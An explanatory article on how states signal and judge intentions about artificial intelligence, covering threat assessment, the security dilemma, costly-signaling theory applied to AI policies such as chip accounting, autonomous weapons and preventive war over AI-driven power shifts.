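# Signaling and judging national intentions in artificial intelligence

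## Threat, capability and intention: the basic ideas

Governments judge a rival by what it can do and what it plans to do. Scholars of international relations call these its capabilities and intentions. Signaling is what a government says and does to change what others believe about it. It is as old as diplomacy, but it has become pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments can count some of a rival's chips, models and weapons, while its plans for them are hidden.

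Suppose a state learns, from satellite images and orders for electrical equipment, that its rival is building a very large AI data center. The rival's companies may want to sell AI services to banks and hospitals, its government may want better defenses against hackers, or its armed forces may want to train systems for planning and running an attack. The halls, chips and power lines could look the same in every case, and one site could serve all three purposes in the same week. The state's guess about the purpose matters a great deal, partly because it could affect whether the state treats the site as a military target. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centers with the airfields and nuclear silos that Cold War militaries kept on target lists, and considers it plausible that sites serving military AI would be targeted.

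### What a state can do and what it plans to do

A state's capability is what it can do with the AI systems, chips, people and weapons it has or will soon have. Counting these resources is not enough to measure it. Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a declassified CIA article that seems to date from the mid-1950s, points out that a capability exists only against a given opposition. For instance, the Soviet Union's capability to start a war in Thailand depended on whether Burma and the members of SEATO, a Western-backed alliance, would support the Thais. Similarly, what a data center lets a state do to its rival depends partly on the rival's defenses.

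Intention is what a state plans, or would choose, to do with its capabilities, now or later. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) sorts the intentions that observers attribute to an adversary into three groups. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. An opportunistic state would like more power but will not pursue it while the sacrifice required looks large. Opportunistic states are the hardest to judge in AI, because a new capability may reduce that sacrifice, and a state that posed no danger last year may then act on ambitions it had all along.

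Rosato (2015), in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argues that a state's aims are different from its plans. A state that wants only security may pursue it peacefully or plan to get it by eliminating its rivals, so others can judge its aims correctly and still not know its plans. Rosato also separates present intentions from future ones. Intentions may change because new leaders take office or because the same leaders reconsider, perhaps in response to new technology or a diplomatic realignment. For example, a government could be honest about what its data center is for and still be wrong about how its successor will use it.

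Rosato concludes that great powers can never be confident about each other's intentions, because the few people who know the plans can lie about them. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to a longer version of this argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* Decades earlier, Kehm was more hopeful, and thought analysts could judge a nation's intentions more accurately than a single commander's, because observable past actions, domestic politics and economic circumstances shape a nation's intentions. Rosato's argument is strong against certainty but weaker against estimation, and a planner deciding how much to spend on defense needs at least a rough estimate.

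### A formula for threat

*How leaders perceive security dangers* (Oren, 2025) reports that for decades the mainstream view was that leaders perceive a threat by deliberately estimating a rival's capabilities and intentions. *The origin of threat assessment* (Greenhough) traces the familiar shorthand for this view to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, which set threat perception equal to estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent.

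Because Singer multiplied capability by intention, the perceived threat disappears if either one falls to zero. Singer was writing about disarmament and proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat receded instead through a change in intention, when the Soviet Union fell.

An analyst could rate the capability and intention of two hypothetical rivals on a scale from 0 to 1. One rival is powerful and fairly friendly, and the other is weaker and more hostile.

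| | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat | Perceived threat if intent is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Rival B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Rival B has a third of A's capability but poses twice the threat. Misjudging a rival's intent matters more when the rival is more capable. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of intent changes the estimated threat from A by 0.09, but from B by only 0.03. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of A's capability changes the estimated threat from A by just 0.01.

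Nobody can measure intent to the nearest tenth, so the formula is only an aid to thinking. A deeper weakness is that it treats the two estimates as independent. Yarhi-Milo describes a school of thought in which changes in a rival's armaments are the best evidence of its intentions. An observer who reasons this way will raise both estimates on hearing about the data center, and if each estimate doubles, the perceived threat quadruples.

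### Planning for the worst

A cautious planner may refuse to guess about intentions and assess threat by capability alone, which amounts to setting intent to 1 for everyone. Perceived threat then equals capability, and the ranking flips, with A looking three times as dangerous as B (see the last column of the table).

Planners have a good reason to focus on an adversary's capabilities rather than its intentions, since plans can change faster than forces can. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that leaders committed to peace "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Kehm recounts how an instructor at the Command and General Staff School, shortly before the Second World War, made the point with the story of a First World War commander who had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. By then, American military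 doctrine had replaced guessing the enemy's mission with the "capabilities doctrine", under which the intelligence officer lists what the enemy is able to do, and the commander tests each possible course of action against everything on the list.

Kehm defended the doctrine but noticed how easily officers strayed from it. One officer who later became a general taught his staff to choose the course of action with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm objected that this assumes the enemy will use that capability, which is a judgment about intentions. Setting intent to 1 is also an estimate of intentions, and for most rivals it is a poor one most of the time.

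Kehm conceded that the doctrine made it easier for leaders to be conservative and tempted intelligence officers to list remote possibilities. He recommended that military estimates cover intentions as well, with the evidence for them set out and rigorously tested, because the enemy may be trying to deceive. The doctrine has two further problems, which the numbers above illustrate. A planner with a limited budget will spend it preparing against A when B is more likely to attack. Those preparations may also frighten A and so raise its intent, which was 0.1 before they began.

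The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how much can depend on judging an adversary's intentions. Stigler (2016) recalls in *Joint Force Quarterly* that President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even", although Stigler thinks Moscow was trying to impose only a small measure of vulnerability on the United States. Scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* note that Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union would go, and that estimates of the number of missiles did not answer it.

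### Signals and indices, resolve and reassurance

An observer who wants to judge intentions needs evidence that a deceiver could not easily produce. Jervis's 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, distinguishes between signals and indices, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. A signal is a statement or action meant to change what others believe about the sender. An index is evidence that observers trust because it is hard for the state to fake or manipulate, either because faking it would require too great a sacrifice or because it comes from a basic characteristic of the state.

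If a rival's foreign minister announces that a new data center will serve hospitals, the announcement is a signal, but a minister with aggressive plans would say the same thing. Scholars call such a statement cheap talk, because a liar can make it as easily as an honest speaker. If thousands of foreign firms run their daily business on the site, their use of it is closer to an index, because few governments could keep up a sham of that size. But it is an index only of commercial use, and would not rule out a military customer at the same site.

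What counts as an index also depends on the observer's theories. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that governments start trouble abroad to distract restless citizens will read riots in a rival's capital as a warning, and will trust the evidence because no government stages riots against itself to create a false impression. A colleague who rejects the theory will not think the riots reveal anything about the rival's foreign policy. Senders can try to make a signal more believable by attaching a cost to it. A policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies four kinds of costly signal to AI: tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs.

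A sender also has to know which belief it wants to change. Resolve is willingness to fight or accept losses over an issue, and a state tries to show it when it makes threats. Reassurance means showing a rival that one does not mean to harm it. An act that serves one purpose can undermine the other. Rosato argues that great powers seldom make deep arms cuts partly because cuts meant to reassure may look like a lack of resolve. Jervis thought the tension was real but manageable, at least among nuclear powers. On his account, states judge how firmly a rival will stand in a particular dispute, not how resolute it is in general. Since states stand firmest over what matters most to them, two rivals can both show that they will defend themselves without either appearing bent on attack. Similarly, a government could promise retaliation for any strike on its data centers while accepting limits on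 how it uses them. On reassurance, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it will not use powerful AI to trample them.

### The security dilemma

Reassurance is difficult because defensive preparations often don't look defensive to the other side. Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also seize German colonies and trade. British ministers saw the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them and tended to overlook how their own fleet looked to Germany.

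Jervis cites a British memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It argued that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line to the district of Seistan, while Russia would gain an *offensive* advantage if it alone built one. If both built, neither would gain an advantage and both would have spent a good deal of money, but Britain would still be better off than if Russia built alone. The memorandum therefore favored building. It never considered the possibility that neither side would build, and it called a railway defensive or offensive depending on who owned it. Nearly the same argument could be made about data centers.

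Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. When defense is easier, states can protect themselves without frightening their neighbors much, and they can risk waiting before they react to an ambiguous move. The second is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. When they can, Jervis thought, the dilemma nearly disappears, because peaceful states can recognize one another and an aggressor gives early warning by acquiring offensive forces before it attacks.

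Governments try to infer a rival's intentions by asking whether a state content with the status quo would have any reason to do what the rival is doing. Jervis notes that new transport links alarm neighbors more when they have no commercial value, because only a military purpose remains. In January 1939, when Neville Chamberlain was told that Hitler was arming for defense, he replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully and asked what it wanted more weapons for. This test can work well, but it helps little with data centers, which nearly always have some commercial use.

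Diplomats between the world wars tried at length to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, with little success. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister said that the only way to tell was to inquire into the intentions of the country concerned, which is circular if the weapons are being studied to learn those intentions. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, and Hitler also built forts. A peaceful state may want offensive arms to retake lost ground or to honor a promise to an ally.

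Rosato concludes from this record that the distinction is of little use for signaling intentions. Jervis's view is more measured and probably closer to the truth. He argues that few weapons serve only for attack, but some serve almost entirely for defense, and observers can often judge which use predominates. The best examples of defensive weapons are fortifications and fixed guns, which can keep an enemy out but cannot move into its territory. AI has no obvious equivalent because, although a data center stays in place, the models trained there can run wherever someone has suitable computers.

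### Why AI is awkward on both counts

Many older technologies had both civilian and military uses. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) compares AI with two of them, railways and nuclear technology. Railways spread everywhere but had no destructive power of their own, while nuclear technology is enormously destructive but governments mostly control it. AI spreads widely and may also do great damage, so observers can infer little about an owner's plans just from the fact that it has AI.

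Much of AI is software, which makes capability harder to count. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) contrast AI with planes and missiles, and call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong. They worry that two sides could each enter a war expecting to win. Intentions are also hard to read from code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the same intrusion into a network may serve espionage, sabotage or defense, and that the intruder may not have decided which. Investigators who captured an AI agent could in principle question it about its purpose, but the answer might reveal little about what the people behind it intend, because its owner may be able to update it quickly.

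Judging intentions in AI also requires deciding whose intentions count. CSET stresses that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may not want what their governments want. Outsiders do not always distinguish between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research which found that Chinese military analysts consistently linked the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players, to American capabilities more broadly. Government contracts make the distinction harder to draw. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

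According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the defense analyst Paul Scharre argues that military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races, and that competition over AI looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. If he is right, it matters a good deal how well governments judge each other's intentions.

Researchers study that problem in several ways. They use formal models to work out which signals a deceiver would lose too much by copying, assuming that observers reason well. Survey experiments and wargames test whether people do reason that way, though with imaginary stakes. Government archives show what leaders and spies believed about past rivals, but most of these cases predate modern AI. For the present, analysts have open sources on AI programs and a growing number of public pledges, which are easier to collect than to interpret.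 Engineers and arms control specialists are looking for ways to check commitments about chips and models directly, so that states would not have to take their rivals' word.

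## Theory: how a signal can be made costly enough to believe

Formal models of signaling start with a government that does not know what kind of rival it faces. Game theorists call this hidden characteristic the rival's type. In the simplest models, the rival is either benign or hostile and knows which it is. The government has only a prior, its estimate before it sees any signal. It revises that estimate by asking which type would have been more likely to act as the rival did.

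### Why rivals discount cheap talk

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is benign at 30%. Once it sees a signal, the chance should become

0.3 × b / (0.3 × b + 0.7 × h)

where b is the share of benign states that would send the signal and h is the share of hostile states that would. If the rival announces that its new data center will serve hospitals, and every state of either type would announce the same thing, then b and h are both 1 and the estimate stays at 30%. That is the first row below. In the other rows, hostile states send the signal less often than benign ones do.

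| Benign states that send it | Hostile states that send it | Chance the rival is benign, after the signal | Chance the rival is benign, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30% | (never happens) |
| 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |

The second row might be a guided tour of the site for foreign diplomats, which a fair number of hostile states would risk. The third might be a proper inspection. Even after an inspection, there is nearly a one in four chance that the rival is hostile. Only the ratio of b to h affects the estimate after a signal, so a signal sent by 20% of benign states and 10% of hostile ones changes the estimate as much as one sent by 80% and 40%. But in the last row, four in five benign states don't send the signal, so the government will usually see none and its estimate will barely change.

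A government can't look up b and h, so it has to use game theory to work them out from what each type would gain and lose by sending the signal.

Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2011) credits the economists Crawford and Sobel with showing that two sides can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer. Allies planning a joint AI project, for example, have little reason to mislead each other about what they want from it. Even rivals can learn from talk when they are bargaining over several issues at once. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that when a state admits that one issue matters less to it, it gives up its chance of winning concessions on that issue, which makes its claim about the other issue more believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia,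 which helped convince Moscow that it would stand firm over Berlin. A hostile state that professes peaceful aims makes no similar sacrifice.

### A price that only honest senders will pay

Suppose winning the other side's trust is worth 10 to an honest sender and 6 to a dishonest one. The honest sender might value trust more because it expects decades of trade from it, while the dishonest one benefits only until the other side discovers the deception. If the signal costs 8, the honest sender gains 2 by sending it and the dishonest sender would lose 2. Only the honest one sends it, so a receiver who understands this can be sure that anyone who sends the signal is honest. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

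At any price between 6 and 10, only the honest sender pays, so the receiver can tell the two types apart. Below 6 both types pay and above 10 neither pays, so the receiver learns nothing. An honest sender would like the price to be just over 6, since anything more is wasted. The receiver also needs a fair idea of what trust is worth to a liar. If it thinks the figure is 9, a payment of 8 will not convince it, even if the sender is honest.

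Yoder stresses that a signal is credible when it would be costly for a dishonest sender, even if it costs an honest sender nothing. The example also assumes that honest states have more to gain from trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that this may be false of a state on the verge of dominance through AI.

### Fearon's model: sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. In the model, a state that wants to deter a challenger chooses how large a signal to send. The challenger then decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the state fights or backs down. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilize troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Fearon called this punishment audience costs.

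Sinking a cost can reveal how determined a state already was, but a public promise to fight can change what the state will do. Suppose that fighting would leave the state 3 points worse off than backing down. If it has already sunk a cost of 4, it loses those 4 points either way, so backing down is still better by 3. If it has instead promised publicly to fight and would lose 4 points by breaking the promise, fighting is now better by 1, so it fights.

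Fearon showed that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and that they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A promise costs nothing to a leader who keeps it, whereas a mobilization costs money whether or not anyone attacks. A determined leader therefore has every reason to make the strongest promise available, so a half-hearted threat is evidence of weakness. The risk of war is greater because a challenger may misjudge the state and go ahead after the state has made it too damaging to back down.

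Leaders do bluff, and Fearon listed this among the puzzles the model leaves open. Trachtenberg studied a dozen great power crises and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. The model explains what would make a threat believable more convincingly than it describes how leaders usually make threats.

The leaders in Fearon's model are trying to show resolve, so they face a penalty for backing down. To reassure a rival, a state has to arrange a penalty for attacking instead. Tying hands in this way should make war less likely, provided that somebody is willing to impose the penalty.

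### Quek's four mechanisms

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in both timing and conditions. A sender bears a sunk cost at the start, whatever it does later, and a tied-hands cost afterwards, only if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) identified the other two combinations, which scholars had not analyzed separately, and called them installment costs and reducible costs. The grid below shows all four mechanisms, using the values from the earlier example (trust is worth 10 to an honest sender and 6 to a dishonest one, and the cost is 8).

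| | The sender bears the cost whatever it does | The cost depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays at the start | Sunk cost. Both types pay 8. Honest sender gains 2, dishonest sender loses 2. | Reducible cost. Both types pay 8, and a sender that keeps its word gets it back. Honest sender gains 10, dishonest sender loses 2. |
| The sender pays afterwards | Installment cost. Both types pay 8 over time. Honest sender gains 2, dishonest sender loses 2. | Tying hands. Only a sender that breaks its word pays 8. Honest sender gains 10, dishonest sender loses 2. |

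In theory, all four types of signal deter a dishonest sender equally well. Those in the right-hand column cost an honest sender much less, but they work only if someone can tell whether the sender kept its word. Those in the bottom row rely on future costs, which may never arrive. If a promise-breaker has an even chance of escaping punishment, a penalty of 8 has an expected cost of only 4, less than the 6 gained by lying. The penalty would have to exceed 12 to deter it. A dishonest sender that can stop halfway through its installments also pays only 4 for something worth 6. Quek suggests that installments a sender could stop paying may need a tied-hands commitment to support them.

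Quek's main example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base on an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it for decades is an installment cost. Quek puts the upkeep of one such base in a NATO country at about $260 million a year, compared with $384 million in total for the special facilities for storing nuclear weapons at existing airbases. The host country's enemies may pay more attention to the risk of an accident or a lost weapon, a risk that also recurs every year.

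The standard example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter. It is expensive to build and does nothing to win a battle, but it saves civilians if war comes. A state that would never fight gets no such benefit. In other cases, the state pays part of the expense of a war early by buying weapons it would need anyway.

In 1970 Jervis wondered why governments pay so much attention to gestures that seem to carry little cost, including President Kennedy's moves in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Quek suggests that these gestures carried costs that scholars were not counting. In October 1962 Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have made a war less damaging to the United States. Khrushchev received the hospital report just before he wrote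 to propose a peaceful settlement. But the same batch of intelligence included news that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

As the Cuban case suggests, most real signals are mixtures. Mobilizing troops costs money at once, improves the odds of winning and makes it embarrassing to retreat. Quek's categories help an analyst take such a signal apart and ask what each piece would cost a bluffer. (In Quek's own survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made threats more credible even when the costs were low.)

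### Four AI policies put to the test

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), the CSET brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, sorts AI policies by these four mechanisms. It defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down or fails to make good. Strictly, that definition fits only the right-hand column of Quek's grid, but the brief's examples cover all four cells. How well an example would work depends on who bears the cost, when they bear it, and whether an insincere state would bear it too. The answers depend on what the state is claiming, since a signal that it wants to avoid accidents may reveal nothing about whether it plans an attack.

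Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models are one of the brief's examples of tying hands. Suppose a defense ministry promises to test every military model before using it. The minister loses nothing by making the promise. If the ministry broke it, the minister would be embarrassed in parliament or with allies, but only if someone found out, and armed forces rarely publish their test records. An insincere state would probably make this pledge, because it is unlikely to be caught. The pledge would be more credible if the ministry gave an auditor or a legislative committee the right to see the records.

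The brief's example of a sunk cost is a large investment in test facilities. Taxpayers pay upfront and the spending is visible, which helps it work as a signal. But a hostile state would also use the testbeds, to make its attack drones more reliable. Much of the money is therefore not a real cost to either a hostile or a peaceful state, because both benefit from the testing. A large test facility is decent evidence that a government takes malfunctions seriously, but poor evidence that its aims are peaceful.

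The brief classes tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers as installment costs. Operators pay for equipment and staff time year after year, and the government gives up some secrecy. A hostile state could easily afford the equipment, but it would find it harder to bear exposure if the records showed a large military training run that it had promised not to carry out. The part of the signal that separates the types therefore depends on the state's conduct, so the brief's label slightly understates the signal's strength. The signal also depends on the accounts being complete, because a state could keep accurate records at one data center while running a second in secret. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes the general point that rivals would need assurance about the systems they know of and also that no others exist.

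The equipment for verification is not ready either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme for checking AI work in data centers. The scheme would need purpose-built verification hardware at each site and a separate data center that both sides trust to run computations without revealing their secrets. The paper estimates that such checks could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Until then, a government can give its rival an account of its chips, but the rival would largely have to take it on trust.

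For reducible costs, the brief suggests investing in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. The developer pays for the research up front and recovers some of the expense later, for example because faults are easier to find. But an insincere state would very likely invest too, since a general planning an attack also wants to know why a targeting model makes mistakes. In Quek's scheme, the refund has to depend on the sender keeping its promise, but here the savings come regardless. The investment could still support the narrower claim that the state will keep its AI systems under control.

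None of the four does much on its own to show that a state will not attack. Chip accounting comes closest because it is the only one a hostile state would have a strong reason to refuse.

### Mixed messages, accidental costs and companies

Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has limits. A government usually sends several signals at once, and they may reinforce or contradict each other. A state might sign a declaration on responsible military AI in the same month that its armed forces announce a new drone program. A rival that already distrusts the state will probably give more weight to the drone program.

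Signals can also be costly in ways the sender did not intend. The brief's example is the American campaign for "democratic AI", which promotes systems that respect privacy and civil liberties. The campaign sends a strong message about American values, but it could cause a rift with partners that do not share them, and it exposes the United States to charges of hypocrisy. An accidental cost makes a signal more believable only if it would have deterred an insincere sender, and a government that did not foresee the cost could not have been deterred by it.

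Companies' actions are harder still to interpret, because companies reckon costs differently from governments and don't mean everything they do as a signal. The brief treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover. That may be good evidence about Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about the United States, whose government neither made the decision nor paid for it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies, their workers, governments, universities and think tanks as a single system through which such signals travel, so a foreign intelligence service may see a gesture aimed at recruits or regulators without understanding its purpose. But CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a company and its government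 can send a powerful signal when their words and actions match.

Being open enough to convince a rival can also conflict with keeping secrets. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that it is inherently difficult to show that an AI program is harmless, partly because AI has so many uses and partly because the necessary evidence may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Brundage does not think the problem is hopeless, and points out that inspectors routinely check chemical factories for weapons production while protecting the owners' trade secrets. Still, an honest state that fears theft of its models may refuse an inspection for the same reason a hostile one would, which makes its refusal look more damning than it should.

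### Why reassurance is harder than threats

The theory of costly signals developed largely around threats. Yoder argues that it does not apply straightforwardly to reassurance, because the sender is tempted to lie in the opposite direction. In coercive bargaining, where states use threats to win concessions, a sender wants to seem more determined and harder to satisfy than it is, while in reassurance it wants to seem easier to live with. Reassurance makes sense only if the receiver is unsure about the sender's goals and can protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. For example, a government that distrusts a rival's AI program might cut off the rival's supply of chips, which gives the rival a reason to look harmless whether or not it is.

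One of Yoder's main arguments is that an honest state can show it will fight more easily than it can show it is peaceful. A state that will fight loses nothing by promising to, and it can use any weapons it buys to prove the point. A peaceful state can cut its forces, forgo a chance to expand, or choose defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient, but each of these may leave it exposed to another state. Suppose the signal that cost 8 in the earlier example also makes an honest state more vulnerable to a third country, at a further cost of 3. The total cost is now 11 and the trust is still worth only 10, so the honest state stays silent. If most benign states reason like this, signals are rare and the receiver can infer little from silence, as in the last row of the first table. A government asked to give up some military use of AI would face this problem if it had more than one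 rival.

Public promises are also less useful for reassurance. Voters may punish a leader who threatens an enemy and then backs down, but they are less likely to mind a broken promise to treat that enemy well. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Allies might punish the broken promise instead, but only if they disapprove of the new hostility and could manage without the sender's protection. A leader could embrace pacifism so publicly that any war would be humiliating, but this would restrain the state against every enemy, including ones that deserve no reassurance.

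Observers may also not know what a signal is about. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which could reflect a desire for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national pride. The United States would care much more about some of these motives than others, so China has an incentive to stress the ones that worry Washington least, whatever its real reasons. Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans. In bargaining, by contrast, states usually want to reveal what they care about most, because they hope to get it. AI seems especially prone to ambiguity about motives. A government that refuses to limit its largest training runs can say it wants economic growth, which will be plausible and may well be true.

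Shifting power makes peaceful intentions harder to signal. A state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well while it is weak, even if its aims are hostile, so other states can learn little from its good behavior about what it will do later. The same shift makes its threats more credible, since it will only become more willing to fight.

Yoder bases the comparison mainly on signals that scholars have proposed, and accepts that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. The argument therefore shows that reassurance faces more obstacles than threats do, not that it usually fails. It also suggests that the most useful reassurance signals for AI would be those an honest state could send without giving up much. Chip accounting that protected commercial and military secrets would be a good candidate, which is why its technical problems matter so much.

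### When no soldiers are at risk

AI may also change how states signal. Armies have long shown resolve by putting their own people in danger. The clearest case is the tripwire force, a small unit stationed near a stronger enemy. It could not stop an invasion, but its destruction would enrage the public at home and make it very hard for the government to stay out of the war. Autonomous weapons, which can operate with little or no human control, let a state send force abroad without that risk. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) reports that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 with no pilot casualties.

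Sterbenz and Trager argue that a threat made with machines can be believable even though it costs less, depending on the opponent. In their framework, a challenger is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is greater than zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it wants and *c* is the cost of the war. Suppose that *p* is 0.8, *v* is 10 and *c* is 9. Then *pv* − *c* is −1, and the threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost of the war to 2, *pv* − *c* rises to 6, and the challenger would carry out the same threat. A weak target that cannot hit back at the challenger's homeland should believe it, even though the challenger has sacrificed nothing to prove its resolve.

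In a war between equals, most of the harm each side suffers comes from what the enemy can do, and autonomous weapons do little to reduce it. A nuclear-armed state that lines up drones on a border has not shown that it would accept the loss of its cities. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect rivals of similar strength to keep using tripwires and other costly signals, and think that a willingness to risk lives will stand out more as machines take over the fighting. This seems right for a crisis between the United States and China. A government that replaced its forward troops with drones to save lives would give up one of its better ways of showing that it meant to stay. Drones could also weaken reassurance, because a state that pulled them back from a border could probably return them within hours, while a division takes effort both to withdraw and to bring back.

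Being able to use force with little loss creates problems even for strong states facing weak ones. Quiet diplomacy often convinces because the speaker is taking a risk, such as provoking the other side to arm or to strike first. A state that would easily win any war risks little, so its private warnings are less convincing. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on their reputations for following through. Relying on reputation is a form of tying hands, and it has the drawback Fearon identified. Both sides may fight over something minor because each is afraid of looking weak next time. Strong states may also start disputes they would once have thought not worth a war.

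RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation that models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, likewise finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely because they improve the prospects of success, lower the economic costs of war and raise the political benefits of fighting. But it also finds that cheaper mobilization could help the United States deter aggression, because a promise to defend another country is more credible when it is easier to keep. The effect of cheaper force on how dangerous the world is may therefore depend on whether it helps aggressors more than the countries trying to deter them.

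Automation could also tie a government's hands more tightly than any promise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens nuclear war if NATO intervenes. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a computer would launch the missiles automatically, nobody in Moscow would have to give the order, and the threat might become more believable. But NATO would have to believe that the system was real and that no one could switch it off, which Russia would find hard to prove without opening its nuclear command system to its enemies.

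## Theory: reassuring rivals when AI could shift the balance of power

The signals that Fearon and Quek studied help a government that does not know what its rival wants. But two governments can understand each other's aims and still go to war if one is about to become much stronger. The rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its new strength, and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a chance. Scholars call this a commitment problem and the attack a preventive war.

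### Why a state may attack a rival it understands

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful deal should always leave both better off than fighting. Many formal models explain the failure to reach one by hidden information, such as one side misjudging what the other will accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that this explanation gives a strange account of some wars. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, but it moved toward war as it became more certain that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

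Powell therefore studied models in which both states have complete information. Two states share a benefit worth 1 a year, and either can fight for all of it. Suppose they are evenly matched now, and a war would destroy a fifth of the benefit. Next year, new AI systems will raise one state's chance of winning to 90%. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year from then on. If it waits, the rising state could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from a war and will settle for no less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.28.

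The rising state could try to prevent war by giving up its whole share this year. If the declining state values each year at 90% of the one before, that offer is worth about 3.5 in total, less than the 4.0 it expects from fighting, so it fights. To prevent war, the rising state would have to promise more than 0.28 in later years, but it would do better to break that promise once it was strong enough.

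The declining state's incentive to attack depends on both the size and the speed of the shift. If the rising state's chance of winning went up only to 60%, the declining state would still get 0.52 a year by waiting and would have no reason to attack. A slower shift gives the rising state more time to make concessions. If its chance of winning climbed to 90% in four equal yearly steps, waiting could be worth as much as 5.3 to the declining state, provided that the rising state gave up its share until the shift was complete.

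The same problem can arise when neither side's forces are growing. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates gives that advantage to its rival. Powell also considers bargaining over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Conceding them weakens a state's position in the next round of bargaining. Advanced chips could be another example.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that models of this kind do not explain how wars end. If promises are worthless before the war, it is unclear why either side would believe them afterward. An attack on a rival's data centers might delay the rival by only a few years, and then the attacker would face the same choice again.

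### Power shift and type shift

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest apply this reasoning to AI. They consider what might happen if the United States were the first to build powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. The United States might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could impose its will on rivals without fear of effective retaliation. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such a lead is possible, but a rival that believes it is possible may attack anyway.

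Patell and Guest call a rival's worst fear "trampling", the use of a lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. They define restraint as a decision not to trample rivals even when it would be easy. They argue that restraint serves American interests, though some readers may see it as a gift to adversaries, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

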